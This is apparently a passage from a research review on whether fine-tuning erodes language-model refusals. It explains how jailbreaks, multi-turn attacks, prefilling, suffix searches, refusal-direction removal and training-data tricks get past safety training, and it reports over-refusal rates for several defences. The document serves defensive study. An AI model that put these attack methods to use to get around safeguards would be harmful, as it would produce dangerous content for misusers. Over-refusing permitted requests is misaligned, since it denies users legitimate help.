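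GSM-Danger tests more than rewording. Its prompts resemble the maths problems that the models had just learned to answer, and they all end with a version of the same harmful request. The models with safety examples also come from a single run. Still, the experiment includes the three models needed to test a claim of preserved safety, and it shows that protection that looked complete on direct requests partly failed on another format.

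None of these studies, including the work on PACT, tests an original model, an ordinarily fine-tuned copy and a protected copy on paraphrases of the same harmful requests. SORRY-Bench includes suitable paraphrases, with its requests reworded in other writing styles, but Fraser and colleagues, for example, used only the basic English version when they tested fine-tuned models.

### Failure to recognise harm, or failure to refuse

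A model might answer a reworded harmful request because it no longer recognises the harm, or it might recognise the harm and answer anyway. The difference matters for protected fine-tuning, because holding refusal tokens in place can't help much in the first case.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, recorded the activations of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the template, just before the response. When a model went on to answer a harmful request, its activations at the first position resembled those for other harmful requests, while its activations at the second resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. The model had therefore represented the request as harmful but did not refuse it.

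They then tested whether the harmfulness signal represents harm by asking the model whether harmless requests could cause harm. The model tended to answer yes when they added the harmfulness signal to its activations, but still answered no when they added the refusal signal. Removing the template's closing markers cut Llama 3's refusal rate on AdvBench from 96.0% to 58.9%, which also suggests that much of the decision to refuse forms after the model has read the request. This could help explain why templates matter so much.

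Zhao and colleagues also report that some jailbreak methods weaken the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal, and that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its internal representation of harm. This suggests that fine-tuned models that comply with harmful requests still represent them as harmful but fail to refuse. The evidence is less direct for reworded requests, because the experiments don't cover simple paraphrases or changes of tense.

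The past-tense results fit both explanations. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's early reasoning models, the summaries of the models' reasoning sometimes included a statement that a request might be harmful, before the models answered it as a historical question. But attacks worked less often when phrased as questions about the future than about the past, and they failed more often in categories such as harassment, where the wording is more conspicuous. Both patterns suggest that recognising harm depends partly on wording.

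They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on 50 others. With refusals making up 5% of the training data, the ASR fell from 74% to zero. Training on so few topics was enough, which might mean that the model already recognised the harm and only had to learn to refuse. However, its refusal rate for harmless requests on similar topics rose from 3% to 22%, so it may partly have learned to refuse questions that merely looked like the training examples.

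## Jailbreak prompts and multi-turn conversations after fine-tuning

Jailbreak prompts and multi-turn conversations test a model's refusals harder than rewording a request does. The evidence is mixed on how much ordinary fine-tuning weakens resistance to them, and there is much less evidence on how much of that loss protected fine-tuning prevents.

### Searched prompts before and after fine-tuning

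In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on six datasets and tested every version with and without attacks. Four datasets are harmless: the Alpaca instructions and three smaller sets on electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity. The other two pair harmful requests with harmful answers.

The three attacks, GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ, use the model's gradients to search for prompt text that makes a compliant answer more probable. Pandey and colleagues ran them on 80 requests from HarmBench, with up to five attempts each. They also tested all 400 HarmBench requests without an attack. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

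| Training data | Direct requests | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.00% | 13.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Alpaca | 17.50% | 16.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Engineering | 17.00% | 15.0% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Law | 17.50% | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 17.75% | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% |
| Harmful answers, first set | 57.00% | 35.0% | 50.0% | 42.5% |
| Harmful answers, second set | 62.25% | 56.3% | 70.0% | 58.8% |

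The largest increase from harmless data was 5 points under GCG, or four requests out of 80, which is weak support for the paper's conclusion that the legal and cybersecurity data made the model more vulnerable. With the legal data, three more copyright requests (for song lyrics, say) succeeded than before, so even this small change has little to do with dangerous content. On direct requests, harmless data changed the result for at most three requests out of 400. Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-7B, which the researchers tested only with PEZ, also changed by little more than a point.

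In this experiment, harmless fine-tuning hardly damaged either direct refusal or resistance to jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues found far more damage when they trained Llama-2-7B on Dolly, especially with a suffix. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. Pandey and colleagues stopped each run once the training loss reached 1.3, and the harmless datasets moved the model's internal activations far less than the harmful ones did, so longer training might have done more damage.

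The attacks were also weak. They succeeded about as often as direct requests against the original model, and less often than direct requests against the model trained on the first harmful set. The exact gaps mean little because the two sets of requests differ, but an attack that barely improves on direct requests can't show much about how well a model resists attacks.

The paper also includes a stronger attack, which adjusts the numerical vectors that represent the prompt instead of choosing words. Such a prompt can't be typed into a chat window, but anyone with the weights could run the attack. Its ASR was 62.5% on the original model. After 500 training steps, the ASR was between 57.5% and 70% for the harmless datasets and about 69% to 70% for the harmful ones. A gap of 40 points or more on direct requests had almost disappeared, because the original model already failed on most requests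 under this attack. A protection method tested only with this attack would have little lost safety to recover, however well it worked on direct requests.

### Rewritten requests and downloaded models

The earlier study *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested models with a different kind of attack, TAP, in which one language model rewrites a harmful request, reads the target's reply and revises its attempt. The resulting prompts are ordinary readable text. GPT-4o rewrote 50 AdvBench requests and judged the replies.

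The ASR rose from 64% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 100% for both of its fine-tuned versions. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it rose from 62% to 100% in three fine-tuned versions, but only to 68% in a fourth, which writes database queries. Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B were already at 100% before fine-tuning, so this attack could not measure whether they got worse.

These results look far more alarming than those of Pandey and colleagues, but they are weaker evidence about fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues downloaded the fine-tuned models from a public repository, so the training data and settings varied from model to model. One comparison is between CodeLlama and Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the same table lists CodeLlama as derived from the Llama 2 base model, so it may never have had the chat model's safety training. The tables also give only the ASR under TAP, which would be 100% both for a model that had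 stopped refusing altogether and for one that still refused every direct request but failed against every TAP attack.

The same paper tested quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. People often apply it after fine-tuning, so it can change a model that has already passed a safety test.

| Model | Original precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
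| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64% | 38% | 42% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | 44% | 50% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 48% | 60% | 50% | 90% |

The 2-bit versions were clearly more vulnerable. The 8-bit results are harder to believe, because 8-bit storage changes the weights least, yet the ASR fell by 26 points for one model and rose by 12 for another. Differences in the test set-up or chance in TAP's search seem more likely causes than a real change in safety. If so, the database model's increase from 62% to 68% is well within the noise.

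*Jagged Robustness* (2026) measured how quantization affects compliance with direct harmful requests. Qwen3-4B complied with 35.9% of 426 harmful SORRY-Bench requests at full precision and 44.1% at 4 bits. The researchers then searched for a suffix that would make the 4-bit model comply while the full-precision model refused. The suffix they found widened the gap from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mostly by making the full-precision model refuse more often. Most of the weakness from quantization was therefore visible without an attack.

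### Can protecting the first tokens stop a jailbreak?

A searched suffix leaves the harmful request in place and makes a compliant opening more likely, while role-play, persuasion and TAP's rewriting change how the request itself reads. A method that protects only the first tokens of a response should therefore help more against searched suffixes than against the other attacks.

Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-million probability of starting a compliant answer to a plain harmful request, and an attacker is searching for a suffix that raises it to one half. The suffix has to increase the natural log of the probability by about 13.1. If ordinary fine-tuning has already raised the probability to one in a thousand, the suffix has to add only 6.2, and a search that used to fail may now succeed. After constrained fine-tuning, the suffix might still have to add most of the original 13.1.

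If a role-play prompt makes the original model give the compliant opening a probability of 0.4, that model is already close to complying. Even a perfect protection method would only keep the probability at 0.4, and the prompt would work about as often as it did before fine-tuning.

Even for suffixes, the constraint does not guarantee this result. It acts on the training answers given the training requests, and neither contains the attacker's suffix. Changes to the weights can therefore affect the model differently when the suffix is present. The attacker can also search for a new suffix using the protected model.

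Pandey and colleagues used searched prompts and Kumar and colleagues used rewritten ones, but neither study included a protected model, so the published results can't confirm the prediction. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had an average ASR of 18.8% under the three searched attacks and 64% under TAP. That difference probably reflects the strength of the attacks, the choice of requests and the judge as much as the kind of attack.

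Self-distillation restored some resistance to suffixes, but it doesn't focus on the opening tokens. LookAhead Tuning does, but Liu and colleagues tested it only with prefilling. A conclusive test would require using both suffixes and role-play to attack the same protected model, its original, and an ordinarily fine-tuned copy.

### Protection beyond the opening

Two methods from 2025 constrain the whole response, so the prediction about first tokens doesn't apply to them.

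Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, define the refusal direction as a model's average internal activations for harmful requests minus its average for harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations tends to make a model refuse, and removing it tends to make the model comply. When they fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue, the direction drifted, with the largest change in the first pass over the data.

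Their method, ProCon, measures how far each activation extends along the direction and penalises any change from the original model. The penalty for a training answer is

Σ |r · x − r · x₀|,

where r is the refusal direction, x is the activation in the model being trained and x₀ is the original model's activation at the same place. The sum runs over every layer and every token of the answer. A moderate penalty reduced the drift and the loss of safety. A penalty about ten times as strong made the model safer still but cost task performance. The improved version therefore constrains the model strongly early in training and then relaxes, and it adds 1,000 safety examples to the data.

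Du and colleagues report that this method preserves safety better than earlier methods on all three models. Several of the earlier methods had seemed to work well after training on simple classification tasks but did poorly after training on reasoning data, which is a reason not to rely on classification results alone.

How much ProCon can help against a jailbreak depends on how the jailbreak works. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts weaken the refusal signal even in a model that nobody has fine-tuned. Holding the refusal direction steady wouldn't repair that weakness. It could keep fine-tuning from making it worse, but the penalty covers only activations on the training data, so this also needs testing with jailbreak prompts.

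*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses a guardrail model, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. The guardrail reads each training answer in stages and gives the text so far a safety score V between 0 and 1. At each token the training loss is

V × (ordinary loss) + (1 − V) × λ × (KL divergence from the original model),

where λ sets the strength of the second term. With V near 1, the model learns the answer as usual. With V near 0, training holds it close to the original model, whether the harmful text comes at the third token or the three-hundredth.

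The table gives safe rates for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after training on harmful examples alone and after training on a 9:1:1 mix of maths problems, harmful examples and safe examples. The safe examples in the mix gave even ordinary fine-tuning some protection. "Filtering" means dropping every example that the guardrail flags.

| Method | Harmful data: HEx-PHI | Harmful data: AdvBench | Mixed data: HEx-PHI | Mixed data: AdvBench | Mixed data: maths accuracy |
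|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.85% | 3.27% | 73.94% | 89.50% | 34.95% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 35.76% | 51.54% | 44.55% | 77.50% | 7.96% |
| Filtering | 56.36% | 79.23% | 83.33% | 94.23% | 35.56% |
| Guardrail-weighted loss | 72.12% | 89.42% | 86.06% | 97.50% | 35.10% |

After training on harmful data alone, the model protected by the new method has a safe rate on AdvBench that nearly matches the original model's 90.19%. Constrained fine-tuning did much worse than it had on Llama 2 and also prevented the model from learning the maths. All these rates, including those on AdvBench, are for direct requests, so they don't show how the protected models respond to jailbreak prompts.

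The paper describes an attack on the training data that exposes a limit of first-token protection. If every harmful training answer starts with a long, safe-sounding passage, the five strongly constrained positions fall inside that passage, and the model can learn the harmful part almost as if it were unprotected. The researchers report that this defeats constrained fine-tuning, while the guardrail-weighted loss still works because the score drops when the text turns harmful. They also show a case where their model refuses a prefilled harmful request that the original model would often continue, and they call this a promising direction for later work.

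Their theoretical guarantee shows why good results on direct requests need not carry over:

Harm(protected) ≤ Harm(original) + √(2ε) + δ.

Here Harm is the share of harmful responses, ε is the average KL divergence between the two models' whole responses, and δ is the guardrail's worst-case rate of missing harmful text. If ε is 0.02, the middle term allows an increase of 20 percentage points. If ε reaches 0.5, the term equals 1 and the bound no longer limits Harm. In a 200-token response, an average divergence of only 0.0025 per token would bring ε to 0.5.

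All the terms also depend on which requests are averaged over. For jailbreak prompts, Harm(original) may already be large, and ε has to be measured again. Prefilling falls outside the guarantee because the divergence weights each position by how often the protected model reaches it. If a harmful opening appears once in 1,000 responses, a divergence of 5 after that opening adds only 0.005 to ε. Prefilling makes that opening certain, so the full divergence of 5 applies.

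### Multi-turn attacks on defended models

In 2024, most tests of defences still used a single message. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared six automated attacks with experienced human testers, who could hold a conversation through a chat interface. The human testers had a much higher attack success rate (ASR) against four defences. They also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from a model that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove such knowledge. The researchers collected 537 successful conversations, averaging about five prompts each.

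Human testers differ from automated attacks in more than the number of turns, because they can also notice why an attempt failed and change their approach. The comparison therefore shows that defences can fail against a more capable tester with a more realistic interface, but it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from having multiple turns.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, tested three automated defences against three automated attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AutoDAN is a single-turn attack. Of the two multi-turn attacks, Tempest explores several branches of a conversation at once, and X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to plan and adjust the conversation. None of the defences retrains the model. PROACT and SAGE were designed for single messages, and Ma and colleagues applied them to each turn separately. Their own defence, THRD, takes the conversation's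 history into account. The table shows the ASR on HarmBench requests, and the last column gives the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts.

| Model and defence | AutoDAN | Tempest | X-Teaming | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 76.9% | 84.3% | 100% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PROACT | 0% | 2.6% | 63.5% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAGE | 0% | 4.9% | 86.2% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, THRD | 0% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 12.4% |
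| Llama-3-8B, none | 60.0% | 84.7% | 86.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, PROACT | 0% | 2.4% | 47.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, SAGE | 0% | 6.7% | 17.5% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, THRD | 0% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 18.8% |

PROACT and SAGE stopped every AutoDAN attack, but on Qwen they let most X-Teaming attacks through. The strangest result is SAGE on Llama, where the model refused 99.6% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, yet X-Teaming still succeeded for 17.5% of the requests. A defence can evidently make a model refuse almost every sensitive-looking message and still fail to stop an attack spread across messages that look innocent one at a time.

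Tempest and X-Teaming are both multi-turn attacks that work well on undefended models, but the single-message defences stop nearly all Tempest attacks and fewer X-Teaming attacks. Ma and colleagues suggest that Tempest leaves signs in individual messages that such defences can detect. A developer who tested only with Tempest could wrongly conclude that a model was safe in multi-turn conversations.

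### How earlier turns affect later refusals

A model's answer depends on the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. Ma and colleagues argue that these replies can make a harmful answer more likely even if none of them was harmful by itself. After four helpful answers on related subjects, for example, a refusal would break the pattern. This fits the finding by Lyu, Cai and colleagues that, within a single response, models tend to continue whatever the most recent text has begun.

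THRD tries to counter this by adding evidence from earlier turns to its assessment of the current one. It gives each message a risk score R from 1 to 5 and then computes

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H,

where H is zero if the history raised no concern and positive if the conversation seemed to be heading towards harm or an earlier reply might have helped with it. With R = 1, the history counts in full. With R = 5, it adds nothing, because the message is already alarming enough. The score gets a further increase when it has not fallen over three turns. Depending on the total, the model answers normally, answers with added safety instructions or refuses.

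In more than 70% of the attacks, the first refusal came at the second turn or later, so a test that sent only the opening message would have missed most of the evidence of an attack. But this figure only describes when THRD detected the attacks. Measuring how the conversation history changed the model's own willingness to refuse would require sending the same final message after different histories and comparing the refusal rates.

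After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the conversation. PROACT and SAGE judged every turn afresh, so an attacker could rephrase and try again. Part of THRD's advantage may therefore come from this rule rather than from its analysis of the history. In real use, one mistaken refusal would make THRD refuse the rest of a harmless conversation. This drawback is hard to see in the table because XSTest consists of single prompts.

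### Protected fine-tuned models over several turns

The published experiments on constrained fine-tuning, LookAhead Tuning and PACT do not test a protected model over several turns. *Shape it Up!* uses multi-turn conversations from the HH-RLHF dataset as harmful training data, not to attack the finished model. Any conclusion about how these methods hold up under multi-turn pressure therefore has to come from models that were not further fine-tuned.

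PROACT and SAGE show that a model can pass even strong single-turn tests and still fail in a multi-turn conversation. Protected fine-tuning aims to keep the original model's behaviour, and X-Teaming succeeded against the undefended Qwen and Llama models on 100% and 86.7% of the HarmBench requests. A fine-tuned version will probably be about as vulnerable as the original unless the protection makes it refuse more.

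Results from the defended models don't show how much additional damage fine-tuning does, because PROACT and SAGE check messages without changing the weights, as fine-tuning does. If the original model already fails every time, as Qwen does under X-Teaming, a fine-tuned copy cannot do worse. Measuring the damage would require a weaker attack under which the original model still refuses a fair share of requests, for instance one with a fixed number of turns and no second attempts.

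First-token protection may do better in conversation than under prefilling, because each turn starts a new response and the attacker has to get past the protected opening every time instead of skipping it. But the protection can only keep the opening close to what the original model would have produced after the same history, and most of the training data for these methods consist of single questions and answers. It is unclear whether the constraint still holds after five turns of conversation.

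Small losses in safety could also add up over several turns. Suppose an attack needs five successful steps in a row and can try five alternatives at each step. If each alternative works with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability (1 − 0.8⁵)⁵, or about 14%. If fine-tuning raises 0.2 to 0.3, the figure becomes 40%. Real conversations won't be this simple, since one success probably makes the next more likely. But the calculation shows how a protected model could score within a few points of the original model on single messages and still be much easier to lead into a harmful answer over a longer conversation.

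## Training models to refuse after a harmful opening

The protection methods in the previous sections try to preserve the original model's safety behavior. If that model complies once its response has started harmfully, even perfect preservation keeps the weakness. Qi and colleagues therefore also tried training the model, before any fine-tuning, to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. There was plenty of room for improvement, because ordinary safety training leaves later token positions almost unchanged from the base model, as Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also found in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. The harder question is whether the improvement survives later fine-tuning.

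### How recovery examples work

Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests that were not in their test sets. For each one, they generated a refusal with Llama-2-7B-Chat and a harmful answer with a copy of that model they had fine-tuned not to refuse. A recovery example consists of the request, the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and then the refusal, which follows without a transition and can begin mid-sentence.

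Training minimises

α · E[−log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log P(y | x′)],

where x is a harmful request, h its harmful answer, r the refusal, x′ a harmless request, y the answer to it and E an average over examples. The first term counts only the tokens of the refusal, so the model learns to refuse after harmful text without learning to write such text. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k takes any value from 1 to 100 with equal probability.

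The second term keeps the model useful by training it to answer harmless requests as it did before. The requests come from Alpaca, and the original Llama-2-7B-Chat generated the answers. With α = 0.2, each batch contained 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones. Training made ten passes over the 256 harmful requests, so each one appeared about five times with a harmful opening, usually of a different length each time.

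Meta has not released the data and procedure it used for Llama 2's safety training, so Qi and colleagues could only train the finished model on recovery examples. They think it would be better to include such examples in safety training from the start.

### Results before any further fine-tuning

The table gives the ASR for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after recovery training. MaliciousInstruct is another collection of harmful requests.

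| Attack | Original model | Recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

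Recovery training cut the number of successful prefilling attacks by more than 90% at all four prefill lengths. The model had trained on this kind of attack, and all four lengths fall within the training range. It had not trained on suffix attacks, for which the ASR fell by about half on HEx-PHI and by 71% on AdvBench. The suffix figures are deliberately pessimistic, because Qi and colleagues optimised new suffixes against each model, ran the search ten times and averaged the three most successful runs.

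The training reduced usefulness only slightly. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding changed by at most 1.3 points. None of these benchmarks measures over-refusal.

Half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals, so the harmful openings might not have mattered. Xie and colleagues provided a control by training four models on the same requests and refusals with and without harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens. CodeAttack, in the last two columns, is a jailbreak that disguises a harmful request as a programming task.

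| Model | Prefilling: refusals only | Prefilling: with openings | Suffix: refusals only | Suffix: with openings | CodeAttack: refusals only | CodeAttack: with openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 82.7% | 3.0% | 62% | 50% | 58.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 64.5% | 0.2% | 42% | 20% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 91.0% | 0.6% | 78% | 40% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 10.0% | 0.2% | 40% | 2% | 73.9% | 73.9% |

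Training on harmful openings accounts for nearly all of the resistance to prefilling. It also helps against suffixes, though how much varies widely, and has no consistent effect against CodeAttack. This is roughly what we would expect if suffixes work partly by producing a compliant opening, which the model has now learned to recover from, while the model may never recognize CodeAttack's disguised requests as something to refuse.

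### Fine-tuning the recovery-trained model on harmless data

Qi and colleagues then repeated their fine-tuning experiments on the recovery-trained model. These are the ASRs on direct requests after ordinary fine-tuning on three harmless tasks, with and without a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start:

| Training data | Original | Original, gradual start | Recovery-trained | Recovery-trained, gradual start |
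|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Recovery training prevented most of the damage, and the model learned all three tasks as well as the original did. A gradual start alone worked about as well on Samsum and SQL Create Context, but combining the two measures worked better than using either alone.

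The two factors from the first section may explain why. In the example there, fine-tuning raised the probability of a harmful opening to 0.3, and direct requests got harmful answers 27% of the time. If recovery training has cut the probability of continuing harmfully from 0.9 to 0.05, the same probability of a harmful opening produces harmful answers only 1.5% of the time. The model may therefore look safe even if it is as likely to open harmfully as a model without recovery training, because it usually refuses after the opening.

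This explanation holds only if the model's ability to turn back survives fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues did not measure that directly, since their durability tests use only direct requests. In the LookAhead Tuning experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K barely changed Llama 2's answers to direct requests but greatly weakened its resistance to prefilling. A recovery-trained model with an ASR of 0.9% on direct requests could have lost resistance to prefilling in the same way. Testing the models in the table with prefilling would show whether this happened, and would require no new training.

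### Fine-tuning it on harmful data

With harmful data, recovery training helps much less:

| Training data | Original | Original, gradual start | Recovery-trained | Recovery-trained, gradual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 53.9% | 37.0% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.0% | 83.6% |

A model that answers more than half of all harmful requests is still unsafe, even if the original would have answered nearly 90%. Recovery training gives no consistent benefit against the backdoor. The preprint describes the recovery-trained model as more durable under fine-tuning, but the published version's "slightly better" describes this table more fairly.

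Fine-tuning on harmful examples directly undoes recovery training, because each example trains the model to continue a harmful answer at every position, whereas a recovery example trains it to stop. The attacker also made 25 passes over the 100 harmful examples, compared with ten passes over the 256 recovery examples. The recovery training is therefore unlikely to have survived intact.

### Probabilities and ranks

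Training a model to refuse after a harmful opening makes refusal the most probable continuation. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that harmful tokens can still rank slightly below the refusal among the likely next tokens. An attacker who can choose tokens during generation can therefore extract harmful content from a model that would refuse under normal sampling.

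An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that after a harmful opening, the model originally gives a harmful next token a probability of 0.6 and a refusing one 0.1, with the remaining 0.3 spread over many other tokens. Recovery training raises the refusing token to 0.98. If the others keep their proportions, the harmful token falls to (0.6 / 0.9) × 0.02, or about 0.013. It is now 45 times less likely than before, but it is still the second most likely token. The training loss at this position is −log 0.98, about 0.02, so further training would do little to lower the harmful token's probability. Measured by ASR under ordinary sampling, the training would look almost completely successful.

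The proposed remedy, PRESTO, adds a training penalty that limits the model's attention to the harmful prefilled tokens. Attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. If the model hardly uses the harmful opening, its candidates for the next token, including those ranked below first, should be more like the ones it would have after the request alone. On three open-weight models, PRESTO reduced the mean StrongREJECT score under the stronger attack by a factor of up to 4.7. The factor alone doesn't determine how much harmful content still gets through, since falls from 0.94 to 0.20 and from 0.47 to 0.10 would both be 4.7-fold.

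How much the criticism matters depends on the attacker's access. If a company's interface lets users write the start of the model's response but the company's software picks every token after that, training on recovery examples may be enough. Someone with the weights controls the whole generation process and could also fine-tune the model, so making an open-weight model resist this attack blocks only one of several ways to misuse it.

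### Removing the refusal direction during training

Recovery examples simulate an attack through the text of the response. DeepRefusal, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, also simulates one inside the model. They compute the refusal direction r̂ (scaled to length 1) once, before training. During training they remove it from randomly chosen activations,

h′ = h − r̂ (r̂ · h),

while the model still has to produce the refusal. They choose layers with probability 0.5 and, within those layers, token positions with probability 0.5, so about a quarter of the activations lose the direction at any time. The model can't rely on one signal at one place and has to rebuild the refusal from whatever remains. The training data also include the recovery examples from their control experiment.

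DeepRefusal's two ingredients, harmful openings and removal of the refusal direction during training, protect against different attacks. Without harmful openings, DeepRefusal had an ASR of 83.7% under prefilling on Llama-3-8B, about the same as training on refusals alone. With them, the ASR was 0.4%, only slightly better than the 3.0% from training on recovery examples alone. Removing the direction helped more against CodeAttack, lowering the ASR from 46.7% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 73.9% to zero on Gemma, though only from 92.5% to 73.5% on Mistral. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the finished Llama-3-8B models during generation, the recovery-trained version complied with 77.7% of harmful requests and the DeepRefusal version with 0.2%. On Llama 2, the DeepRefusal version complied with 36.9%.

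Stronger training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Llama-3-8B refused 20.0% of 200 harmless prompts from XSTest and a similar collection, OR-Bench, after recovery training, and 28.5% after DeepRefusal. When Xie and colleagues removed the refusal direction everywhere during training instead of at random, the model refused 49.5%. The training data included other prompts from both collections to reduce over-refusal, so the model could refuse less familiar harmless prompts more often.

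Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning attacks from their work, so their experiments can't confirm the hope that a refusal spread over many layers is harder to damage by accident.

### Answering first and checking afterwards

Some jailbreak prompts make a harmful request look innocent, but the answer still looks harmful. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model to summarise the answer it would give and check the summary against safety policies before writing a final response. The user sees only the final response.

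Cao and colleagues' dataset has 80,426 examples, which include harmful and harmless requests, both plain and in the style of jailbreak prompts. For a harmful request, an uncensored model writes an answer, another model summarises it, and a third writes an analysis that names the policy it breaks. The final response is a refusal or, for requests about self-harm, an offer of support. Cao and colleagues report that their method resists jailbreaks better than 13 other defences, with low over-refusal, and find that training on 500 examples works about as well as training on the full set.

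These examples closely resemble recovery examples, since the model again learns to refuse after harmful text, but they read naturally and give an explicit reason for the change of course. One drawback, which Qi and colleagues avoided, is that the model learns to write the harmful summary, and anyone who runs the model can read it. A version trained with reinforcement learning addresses this by rewarding safe summaries as well as safe final responses.

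Prefilling is a demanding test for this design because the prefill's position matters. The model was trained on harmful openings inside the summary, which leave the check in place, but a harmful opening in the final response comes after the check or replaces it. Results could differ between the two positions as widely as they did for GPT-OSS-120B, which resisted prefills in its reasoning but not in its answer.

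Later fine-tuning on harmless data might also teach the model to skip the check for harmful requests. Cao and colleagues made a variant that skips the check on ordinary questions to save time. They needed only 1,000 ordinary instruction examples in the training mix to teach it to do so, whereas a customer's task data would consist entirely of answers without a check.

### Restoring refusal during generation

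*J-Anchor* intervenes while the model generates, without changing its weights. The method builds on measurements of the model's activations during a prefill. The researchers projected these activations onto directions associated with words such as "cannot" and "illegal" to track refusal and harmfulness signals at each token. Both signals weakened as the prefill grew longer. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, but the harmfulness signal was still above that level.

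The method reads both signals just before the response begins, when no prefill has yet affected them, and sets a target for each refusal component:

target = ρ × max(refusal signal, harmfulness signal).

The signals are measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests, and ρ is 2 or 3 depending on the model. If a component falls below its target during the prefill, the method adds back the difference. Once the model starts generating its own tokens, the method does this only if the component has also fallen below its starting level. The method uses a threshold on the initial signals to turn off the intervention for requests that seem harmless.

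The table gives the ASR on StrongREJECT under a short fixed prefill and a 500-token prefill, along with the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models refused.

| Model | Short prefill: undefended | Short prefill: J-Anchor | 500 tokens: undefended | 500 tokens: J-Anchor | Over-refusal: undefended | Over-refusal: J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 0.3% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
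| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 0.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 6.4% |

On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, 11.5% of the 500-token attacks still succeeded. Zhang and colleagues' *Any-Depth Alignment* includes a defence that uses a trained classifier to detect harmful responses. This defence stopped nearly as many attacks on the three models in the table, but with it Gemma refused 60.4% of the harmless prompts and Qwen3.5 refused 40.8%.

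The low ASR on Gemma doesn't establish that the model returned to refusing. When the researchers applied the same kind of correction along random directions, Gemma's ASR also fell to 0.3%, whereas the ASR on the other models stayed between 34.5% and 80.5%. The judge checked for harmful content, so it would count a disrupted or incoherent answer as safe.

All four models were tested as released, so it is unknown how well the method would work on a fine-tuned model. It might still work, because Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal representation of harm, and J-Anchor can set its target from the harmfulness signal even if the refusal signal is weak. But fine-tuning could also shift the activations away from the directions and averages that J-Anchor computed beforehand, or push the initial signals below its threshold. Only a party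 that controls the running model can use this defence, and an attacker with the weights would leave it out.

### Jailbreak resistance under harmful fine-tuning

The experiments so far either leave out later fine-tuning or test its effects with direct requests. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with models trained to resist jailbreaks and then fine-tunes several of them on harmful data.

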